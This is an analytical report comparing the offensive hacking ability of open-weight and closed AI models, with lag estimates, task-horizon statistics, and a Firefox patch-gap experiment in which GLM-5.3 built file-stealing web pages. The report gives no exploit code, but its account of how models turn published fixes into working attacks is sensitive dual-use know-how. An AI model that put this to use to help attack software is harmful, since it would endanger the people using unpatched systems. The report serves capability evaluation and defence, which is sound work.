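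Z.ai's table lists Mythos 5's scores under the name of the public model, Fable 5, so a reader could assume that any Fable 5 customer would get the 78.0%. The filters on Fable 5 could make a customer's score much lower.

Restricted access also determines which defenders benefit from the lag. A small security team outside these programmes can prepare only with public models, whose filters may interrupt its work. Anthropic acknowledges that hacking safeguards are hard to design because attackers and defenders use the same skills.

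According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Axios reported that Z.ai itself let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, before it released the weights. The delay gave those partners a two-week head start, whereas Anthropic can keep Mythos 5 restricted for as long as it likes.

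Restricted access may also matter less than the benchmark scores suggest. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. It also reported that Aisle, an AI security company, claimed its agents were outperforming Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a product to promote, but the claim is plausible, since good software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. If so, a defender without access to Mythos could close part of the gap by building such software around a public model, and an attacker could do the same with an open-weight one.

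## How the gap has changed over time

Testers stop using hacking tests once they become too easy for models, and the harder tests that replaced CAISI's 2025 sets are too new to show a long trend. To tell whether open-weight models are catching up, testers have to place models from different years on one scale and convert the gaps between them into months.

### Combining tests into one scale

CAISI's ability scale comes from item response theory, the statistics of scoring exams. Written as a probability instead of odds, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

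p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. With 400 points for a tenfold change in the odds, one unit of θ is worth about 174 points.

Two models can be compared without sharing any tests if a third model links them. Suppose model A took only the 2025 tests, model C took only the 2026 tests, and model B took both. If A is 200 points below B on the old tests and C is 150 points above B on the new ones, then C is 350 points above A. CAISI linked 35 models through 16 benchmarks for its May 2026 chart. Errors can also carry through these links. If B's training data included solutions to the old tests, its measured lead over A would be too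 large, and so would C's.

In that evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points across five areas and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time (14 ÷ 15). The same 460 points look different on easier and harder tasks:

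| Task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 99.5% | 6 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Hard | 7% | 50% | 43 points |
| Average of the three | 50% | 81% | 31 points |

Judging by the averages of 50% and 81%, the odds of success differ about fourfold, but on each of the three tasks they differ 14-fold. Averaging hides part of the gap because the two models score almost the same on the easy task. The same happens with the real scores. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, which would make GPT-5.5's odds of success only about five times as high. CAISI finds a wider gap because it estimates the difficulty of each task separately.

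Both scores have a 95% margin of error of 28 points, so the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which means odds 11 to 18 times as high. These margins cover random variation but not the effect of the choice of tests.

To convert the gap in points into a lag in months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates. It draws one straight line through the American models that set a new record and another through the Chinese ones. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag. As long as the American line rises steadily, the lag equals the gap in points divided by the points American models gain each month.

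### Lag estimates from 2025 to late 2026

Several organisations have estimated the lag, mostly using their own methods. The latest hacking estimate is in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which Epoch AI published on October 16. Lee and Barry used a hacking version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI originally built this version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building.

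The table lists the estimates in the order in which the open-weight models came out:

| Open-weight models | Estimate | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases from January to September 2025 | UK AISI, July 2026 | unpublished hacking tests | 6–10 |
| Models up to late 2025 | UK AISI, December 2025 | general ability, from other organisations' data | 4–8 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, 2026 | length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
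| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, May 2026 | item response scale, five areas | 8 |
| V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, July 2026 | short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | item response scale, hacking only | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, September 2026 | hacking tests | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry, October 2026 | hacking index, counted back from October | 6–7 |

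UK AISI is the only tester to have estimated the gap at two different times. Its two hacking estimates are the main evidence for the claim that the gap is closing. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, repeated that claim in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*.

The newer figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. Clark puts GLM-5.2 4.3 months behind on AISI's short tasks and V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put V4 Pro five to eight and a half months behind. On AISI's simulated company network, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older.

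The older figure of six to ten months is harder to check because AISI has not named the models it tested in 2025 or published their scores. In 2026 it tested only the two models that looked most likely to lead the open-weight group. If the 2025 tests included weaker models, some of the improvement comes from AISI choosing stronger models to test.

CAISI's estimate of the overall lag also fell, from eight months for V4 Pro in May to six for GLM-5.2 in July, but the two figures come from different sets of tests. CAISI's July list of benchmarks omits ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had one of its worst results. In the July results, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about two points of each other on every software, science and mathematics test. The two-month drop therefore probably reflects GLM-5.2's better hacking and the missing test more than broad progress.

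CAISI found that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by four months, while Lee and Barry found a lag of six to seven. The figures differ mainly because Epoch AI counts back from its publication date, two months after GLM-5.3's release. Fasano and colleagues, writing at the end of September, say models like Mythos Preview arrived five months after its announcement. All three place GLM-5.3 roughly level with closed models from spring 2026. Epoch AI's two-month delay also accounts for most of the difference between Lee and Barry's figure and AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, so comparing those figures does not show that the lag has grown.

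### The length of hacking tasks

METR's 50% time horizon also works for hacking tasks. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a first attempt to measure it, from June 2025. Peters applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found that the best models of the time had a horizon of six minutes when given only one try at each task.

Lyptus Research's larger 2026 study used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* reports that ten offensive security professionals helped set the time estimates. The tasks came from sources ranging from simple command-line exercises to Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. The study covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, both from February 2026. These two newest models had time horizons of just over three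 hours.

GLM-5, also released that February, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months. The study found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the lag was calculated from that trend, GLM-5's horizon was roughly an hour and a half, about half that of the best closed models.

The estimate rests on one open-weight model and a budget of two million tokens per task. Rerunning only the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, with ten million tokens, raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The gain equals about ten months of progress at that rate of doubling, nearly twice the lag the study measured, though part of it may have come from the second attempt. The effect on the lag depends on how much GLM-5 would have gained from the same rerun, but the published summaries give a larger-budget result only for GPT-5.3-Codex.

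A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on who measures it. In mid-2025, when Peters measured six minutes, UK AISI put the best models at over an hour on its own tasks. Peters and UK AISI used different tasks, time estimates and setups. Because such differences affect the results so much, Peters' six minutes and Lyptus's three hours can't be joined into one trend. The lag between open and closed models is safer to compare across studies, because each study tests both groups on the same tasks with the same setup.

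### The lag in general ability

Most estimates of the lag in general ability are shorter than those for hacking. Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models trailed closed frontier models by an average of four months, or eight points on its general index, from January to May 2026. In October 2025 it had estimated an average of three months and seven points. The gap grew slightly between these two estimates, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes open models as getting closer to the best closed ones.

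A change from three months to four is well within the uncertainty. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. Based on the interval alone, Kimi K2.6 could have been anywhere from eight months behind the frontier to level with it. Some of that uncertainty is probably shared by all the models and cancels out in a comparison, and an average over several releases varies less than one model's score.

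Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published the most recent estimates on December 3. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version. For each open-weight model, Raschka took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score:

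| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the model's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late November counts as an open-weight result. Kimi scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's release. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months further behind than Kimi.

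These figures show no clear trend. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, trailed by about as many days as Kimi K3.1 Pro did more than two years later. Raschka's method leaves out closed models with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, applied a similar method to the Intelligence Index and found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The size of the drop depends on the starting point, because DeepSeek R1, released one month after V3, was only about four months behind on Raschka's scale.

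V4 Pro's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. It was 2.2 months behind closed frontier models on the Intelligence Index, about five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's five areas. That range of nearly six months is larger than the narrowing AISI reported for open-weight models as a group between 2025 and 2026.

*How far behind are open models?* found longer lags on private tests than on public ones. Hosting faults may explain part of this difference, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data. The trend over time was the same on both kinds of test.

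A model can also be close to the frontier in general ability but far behind on hacking. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index, but it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about exploits from those answers.

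The evidence for this explanation is thin, because Kimi K3 would also have scored low if Moonshot had put little effort into security training. A month later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits after Z.ai trained it in practice environments. A developer can therefore teach a model to build exploits without relying on a rival's filtered answers.

### How fast closed models are improving

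A five-month lag means a larger gap in capability when closed models are improving quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could handle was doubling every eight months. Its December report treated eight months as an upper bound, so the doubling time may have been shorter.

In February 2026 AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months. It measured the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time within 2.5 million tokens, starting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than this trend predicted. AISI couldn't say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models solved nearly all of the longest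 tasks in the set, which left too few failures to measure the next increase reliably.

Other estimates of the doubling time are similar when they cover the same years:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on the Lyptus study | since 2019 | 9.8 |
| The Decoder, on the Lyptus study | since 2024 | 5.7 |
| Peters | up to June 2025 | about 5 |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | 8 |
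| UK AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| METR, software tasks | since late 2024 | 4.2 |

Estimates that start in 2024 or later are shorter than those that start earlier, which suggests that progress has sped up. Peters' estimate is the least certain because it is based on five benchmarks and single attempts.

If open-weight models lag by L months and task length doubles every D months, the best closed models handle tasks roughly 2^(L/D) times as long as the best open-weight models do. With AISI's figure of a six-to-ten-month lag for 2025 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, closed models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long. With the 2026 lag of four to seven months, the ratio falls to between 1.8 and 2.8.

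If the older doubling time of eight months applied in 2025, the ratio of task lengths that year would have been 1.7 to 2.4, and the shorter lag in 2026 would not have brought open-weight models any closer in the length of task they could handle. The estimate of 4.7 months covers 2025 more directly, so it is more likely that open-weight models did catch up somewhat. Neither calculation includes the jump of April 2026.

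### Narrowing in months, widening in points

CAISI's charts can give the impression that the gap is growing. The Decoder describes both lines on the July hacking chart as climbing, with Chinese models always behind. AISI's headline that same month was about a narrowing lag. These impressions can both be right, because the difference in capability at a given date can grow even as open models take less time to reach the level closed models had already reached.

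In CAISI's May scores, V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, released the same week as V4 Pro. GPT-5.5's release more than doubled V4 Pro's gap to the leader in points, but V4 Pro was still level with GPT-5, which came out eight months before it.

When the frontier advances faster, the lag in months can shrink without open-weight models getting any closer in points. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 points, as CAISI's match with V4 Pro implies, the best American scores rose by about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 and by another 260 in the next two and a half months. A 200-point gap is a lag of six months at the first pace but only about two months at the second. This could partly explain AISI's shorter lag, since its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7.

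The April jump did not lengthen the lag on exploit building, because GLM-5.3 nearly matched it within about four months. In July, the best open-weight model on ExploitBench, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by 44 points. In August, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 24 points, according to Z.ai's figures. One release nearly halved the gap in a month, so a trend line fitted in July would have predicted the August gap poorly.

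The charts have few points. A line for Chinese models depends only on those that set a new record, so each release can change its slope. Kimi K3's point on the July chart comes from ExploitBench alone. If the model is better at other kinds of hacking, that point is too low and the lines look further apart than they should.

Closed models have improved since August, and on December 1 AISI described a rapid advance in hacking ability since April. If no open-weight model has overtaken GLM-5.3 at hacking, then in early December open-weight models were at a level that closed models had reached about eight months earlier, by Epoch AI's method of counting. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have overtaken GLM-5.3, since it leads open-weight models in general ability.

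The lag in hacking probably narrowed by about two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI's comparison suggests this, and the estimates for GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 at release (5.7, 4.3 and about four months) are consistent with it, although they come from different tests. The evidence for any further narrowing since June is much weaker, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 trailed by about the same amount. Measured in points, the gap has varied too much between releases to show a trend. The quickest way to check whether the lag narrowed would be for AISI to publish the 2025 models' scores on its 70 short tasks.

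## Open-weight models against real software

Benchmark tasks use flaws that someone has already found, or networks built for the test. There is much less evidence on what open-weight models can do to software in everyday use. That evidence is mainly one controlled experiment on the Firefox browser, some large counts of flaws that developers say their models have found, and a dispute over how much harm the spread of these abilities has done.

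### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so its security fixes appear in the source code before users receive them. The delay between the two is called the patch gap. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements and doesn't describe the flaws. An attacker who can pick out the security fixes learns about flaws that users' browsers still have.

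Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. The model had up to 48 hours in an offline sandbox to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it and send the file to the attacker. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

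GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Each version stayed current for just under a week on average, so an attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still have had four or five days before the next update.

The researchers gave the model one instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and no further help. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 identified which changes mattered for security, chose the flaws and worked out how to combine them. People had done a lot of work beforehand, though. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox tests, including preliminary runs and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker wouldn't need the offline environment but would need some trial and error, so a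 first working attack would probably cost more than $1,000.

The result is better evidence of original work than a score on old public flaws. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 before the first of the six versions came out, so the model almost certainly did not see the fixes in training. It also had no internet access, so it could not look up anyone else's solution.

Six successes out of six are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because the Firefox versions share most of their code. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 combined with a flaw from the patch gap to get around Firefox's normal protections. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect that fix to make future attacks of this kind harder. GLM-5.3 needed the unpublished flaw as well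 as the published fixes, so Mozilla could not have stopped these attacks just by describing its fixes more discreetly.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome all failed, although Epoch AI spent about as much on them. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot has since published its weights. They didn't test open-weight models on software whose source code is private.

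The experiment can't measure the gap between open-weight and closed models on its own, because Epoch AI's summary gives no result for a closed model. The nearest comparison is a test Anthropic ran on its own models. Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help, and from eight of 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is private. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, built fewer.

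Mythos Preview's eight successes out of 18 and GLM-5.3's six out of six are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted successes per patch and Epoch AI counted them per release. GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fix in each release. A model that can exploit 44% of patches would succeed with at least one of five about 95% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. The goals also differed, since Anthropic required code execution and Epoch AI required a stolen file. These results are consistent with GLM-5.3 being either better or worse than Mythos Preview at this work.

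### Z.ai's 2,436 flaws

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it pointed to its public ledger, which listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated 107 of the flaws critical and 990 high. It dated the oldest to 1981 and said the flaws had existed for 26.6 years on average before anyone found them.

News reports differed on which model found the flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) attributed them to GLM-5.3, while Axios reported that Z.ai credited its GLM models as a group. The ledger also names the organisations that submitted the findings, and in August the IT company noze reviewed these names in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*. The company Clouditera Security had submitted 1,364 findings, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security company nsfocus had together submitted another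 742. noze concluded that the numbers reflected a joint disclosure programme and not the ability of one model.

Only 53 of the 2,436 flaws, about 2%, were public in August, so nobody outside the programme can confirm the total, the severity ratings or the average age. The public flaws have numbers in the CVE catalogue and include some in the Linux kernel, the operating system FreeBSD and the browser engine behind Apple's Safari. A CVE number is good evidence that a flaw is real, but it doesn't show which model found it or how much a human researcher contributed. Keeping the rest secret while maintainers work on fixes is normal practice, since publishing them would help attackers.

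Checking suspected flaws can greatly reduce their number. noze cites an experiment in the CyberGym paper in which agents looking for new flaws produced 759 crashes across 60 projects. Only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest versions, and after people examined those by hand, nine distinct, previously unknown flaws remained. That is about 84 crashes for every confirmed flaw. Z.ai's entries presumably passed some review before reaching the ledger, but readers can't tell how strict it was.

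### Why the counts don't measure a gap

Companies with closed models also publish counts of the flaws their models find, the best known being from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

| Programme | Models | Software | Flaws reported | Known about the checking |
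|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's ledger, August | GLM family, open | 269 open-source projects | 2,436 | 53 are public |
| Project Glasswing, by September | Mythos Preview, closed | critical software | more than 10,000 | participants looked for and reported the flaws |
| OpenAI, November | GPT-6 Cyber, closed | Firefox | 81 | OpenAI suggested fixes, and Mozilla has begun sending out updates |

Glasswing's total is about four times Z.ai's, but this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is four times better at finding flaws. A neglected project with ten million lines of code will yield more flaws than a small one that experts have already searched, whichever model is used. So 81 flaws in one heavily tested browser may be a more impressive result than hundreds in old programs that nobody maintains.

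Effort matters just as much, but none of these totals comes with the number of tokens used or the hours that security researchers spent directing the models and reviewing their output. A weaker model with ten times the budget could easily produce a longer list of flaws. The programmes also affect one another, because once one reports a flaw and the maintainers fix it, the others have one fewer to find.

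A fair comparison would give an open-weight and a closed model the same software, budget and tools on the same day, and have the same people check every finding without knowing which model it came from. Lebovic's private test of ten simulated break-ins comes closest, but it used flaws the researchers had already found.

The counts show that open-weight models can help find real flaws on a large scale. The controlled tests on known flaws are much better evidence of how far these models trail closed ones.

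### The dispute over what the narrowing gap has meant

If GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview, its release tests the warnings people made in April, when Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell. GLM-5.3 comes closest to Mythos Preview at building exploits. On Lee and Barry's broader hacking index, it scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, which could be below Mythos Preview's level.

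Lambert argued in early autumn that those warnings amounted to a testable prediction, and that it was failing. The October 30 follow-up quoted some of them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic's own announcement had said the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to careless developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers got the model, a prediction Lambert found more reasonable.

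Lambert reconsidered because of a run of critical flaws in widely used software in October, including one in the programming platform GitLab. Some people called the month "Black October". Reported hacks also increased, and the Wall Street Journal described the specialists who respond to attacks as overstretched. Lambert kept to most of the original argument but regretted writing that the world would have been "fine" with an open-weight Mythos without defining "fine". Lambert conceded that the word undersold what was coming to people who had not expected a turbulent period.

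Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but that defenders could benefit from the model too.

The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because Anthropic's claim is about what attackers can do and Lambert's is about how much damage has followed. Attackers could become much more capable and still cause little extra damage if they lack the time, the interest or the other skills an attack requires. Lambert uses the Firefox experiment to make this point, since an attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. This is an obstacle but not a large one, because criminals have long used emails and advertisements to draw people to harmful websites.

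Epoch AI's result supports Anthropic's claim about ability. An attack that used to require scarce expertise or access to a restricted model now costs about $1,000 with a model anyone can download. The result provides little evidence about damage, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Others doubt that Mythos Preview's level is the right threshold to watch. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task, such as building exploits, limits most cybercrime, but that a private agent could help with many tasks at once. On this view, the change began with GLM-5.2 in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives this argument some support by describing serious hacking operations from December 2025 to August 2026 in which suspected state groups,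 criminals and political activists all used Claude models below the Mythos class.

People also disagree about what to do now that the weights are public. Lawfare published the view that dangerous models cannot be kept from bad actors, and that governments should focus on securing their own and private systems. Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated.

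### What evidence could settle it

The October surge in reported flaws can't settle the dispute. Attackers and defenders both search for flaws, so the rise may mean that defenders are finding more of them before attackers do. The surge also came after several strong closed models had appeared, any of which could have found the flaws. In late April, four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, Chmura predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase. If such attacks have increased, stronger closed models, GLM-5.3 and ordinary criminal activity are all possible causes.

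The most direct evidence would be investigations of real attacks that identify the model used. Anthropic could describe its cases because the attackers were using its servers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no records with the developer, and the victim usually sees only the attack itself. News reports don't reliably identify the model either. Axios reported on an attack on Taiwan's government that involved open-source AI agents, but an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

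Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, however, and those companies could look for misuse. Epoch AI ran GLM-5.3 through such services, including Z.ai's own, and none refused or stopped the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise. If hosting companies published regular reports on misuse, as Anthropic does, the reports would show at least some of it, but they would miss the most careful attackers, who have the most reason to run their own copies.

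The timing of attacks could provide indirect evidence of whether open-weight models have made the patch gap more dangerous. If they have, attacks since late August on newly fixed flaws should have started sooner after each fix, especially in open-source software, where anyone can read the fix. Closed models improved over the same months, so investigators would need to compare attacks that closed models' safeguards would probably block with attacks they would allow. A few months is also a short time to look for damage, because victims may not discover a break-in until long afterwards.

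An experiment could measure what people can do with a model without waiting for attacks. In a 2024 Meta study, volunteers attempted hacking challenges with and without Llama 3, and researchers could repeat that design on realistic targets. One group would get GLM-5.3, another a public closed model with its safeguards on, and a third only ordinary tools. If the GLM-5.3 group did no better than the closed-model group, it would be hard to argue that GLM-5.3's release had significantly helped attackers. If it did much better, Lambert would need to explain why attackers would not use the advantage.

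## Whether the shortfall is security knowledge or sustained agent work

When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated company network, UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or could not sustain a long task. If open-weight models lack security skills, developers can probably teach those skills with practice on security tasks. If the models instead struggle with long tasks of any kind, their hacking should improve as they get better at ordinary software projects, even without security training.

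### What each explanation predicts

If the problem is security skill, the model fails because it can't do a particular step, such as recognising a certain type of flaw or turning it into a working exploit. It would fail that step even if testers gave it nothing else to do. If the problem is sustained work, the model can do each step in isolation, but over a long run it loses track of a password it found earlier, returns to dead ends, fills up its context or stops too soon.

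A model that lacks a security skill is likely to fail the steps that need it, even when it starts them fresh. A model that is weak at sustained work is likely to pass any step it starts fresh, but less likely to pass the same step after working through the earlier ones in a full run, and this gap grows as the run goes on. A model can have both problems.

| Test | If security skill is missing | If sustained work is weak |
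|---|---|---|
| Short security tasks | wide gap to closed models | small gap |
| Long software tasks outside security | small gap | wide gap |
| Where runs on a network end | at the same few steps | at many steps, more often late |
| Fresh start at the step where the model stalled | it still fails | it gets through |
| Larger budget or better memory | little help | a lot of help |

### What the scores suggest

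GLM-5.2's results mostly fit a shortfall in sustained agent work rather than security knowledge. It trailed closed models by four months on AISI's short tasks but by almost seven on The Last Ones, a longer test, and it was well behind them on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. CAISI found that it lagged less on hacking than it did overall. In Lebovic's private break-in tests, the older GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6.

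GLM-5.2 is also fairly good at recognising flawed code. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) has an agent search a read-only copy of a project and name the files that contain a flaw. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed files and wrong ones. Over 500 tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 0.186, GPT-5.5 0.229 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0.152. On projects whose flaw the maintainers had already fixed, GLM-5.2 correctly reported no flaw 58% of the time, against 28% for GPT-5.5. Safety training may have lowered some closed models' scores, but GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much less here than on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, where it solved little more than half as many.

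Kimi K3, by contrast, trailed closed frontier models by only about three months in general ability, but in July it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, which the strongest closed models often did. This suggests that it lacked a security skill.

Building an exploit also takes sustained work, so a low score can come from weak security knowledge or from difficulty keeping up a long task. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had agents write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.2 solved every version of the task, but the hardest took it 50 million tokens and just over three hours.

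Heelan argues that exploit building suits today's models because an agent can work offline, check each attempt automatically and try again. Inside a real network, a wrong move can get the attacker caught and end the attack, so extra tokens may help less there. The Last Ones has no defenders, which makes it more like offline work than a real break-in is, and means that detection can't explain why GLM-5.2 stalled.

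The steps of that attack also call for different skills. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones that include exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. A model that is weak at reverse engineering could get stuck at that milestone even if it could complete all the later ones.

### If every step had the same chance

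A longer lag on simulated networks doesn't prove that a model handles long tasks badly. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from AISI's tests. Suppose an agent passes each of the 32 steps with the same chance p, and the run ends at the first step it fails to pass. It then finishes the attack with probability p³². The average number of steps it completes is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

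Choosing p to match the average progress that UK AISI and CAISI measured gives:

| Model | Average steps | Chance per step that fits | Predicted full runs | Observed full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 1 in 10 |
| Strongest closed models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 6 and 7 in 10 |

On a test of single steps, the two models would score 96% and 99%, a difference that most tests are too small to detect. Over 32 steps, the difference in the share of runs finished would grow to 55 points, even if neither model ever lost track of anything.

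The observed rates are lower than predicted, but ten runs per model are too few to rule out chance. A model with a true rate of 25% would finish at most one of ten runs about a quarter of the time. Two models with a true rate of 80% would together finish 13 or fewer of 20 runs about 9% of the time.

The failed runs also got further than they would if every step carried the same chance of failure. Kimi K3's failed runs averaged about 15 steps, compared with an expected 12. The closed models' failed runs averaged about 22, compared with an expected 15, assuming that the models with six and seven full runs are the ones that averaged 28.5 steps. This suggests that either the later steps are harder or the agents get worse as the record of their work grows.

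GLM-5.2's stall doesn't fit a constant chance of success at each step either. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, but with a lower chance at every step it should have fallen behind from the start. The stall looks more like an obstacle at a particular point, which could be a skill that the next step requires or a record too long for GLM-5.2 to handle.

### What repeated runs add

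Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, and its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is about a third of its 50% horizon. DeepSeek R1-0528 doesn't fit this rule. Its 50% horizon of 31 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about ten minutes, but METR measured less than four. Kimi K2 Thinking came closer, with a measured 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a predicted one of 19.

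In 2026, Ord concluded from later analyses that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. This would count against the explanation that models are weak at sustained work, which predicts that the risk rises. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show how the risk changes within a task. If a model finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible, whatever their length, the long tasks it completes will mostly be easy ones, so the risk will seem to fall with length even if it is constant within each task.

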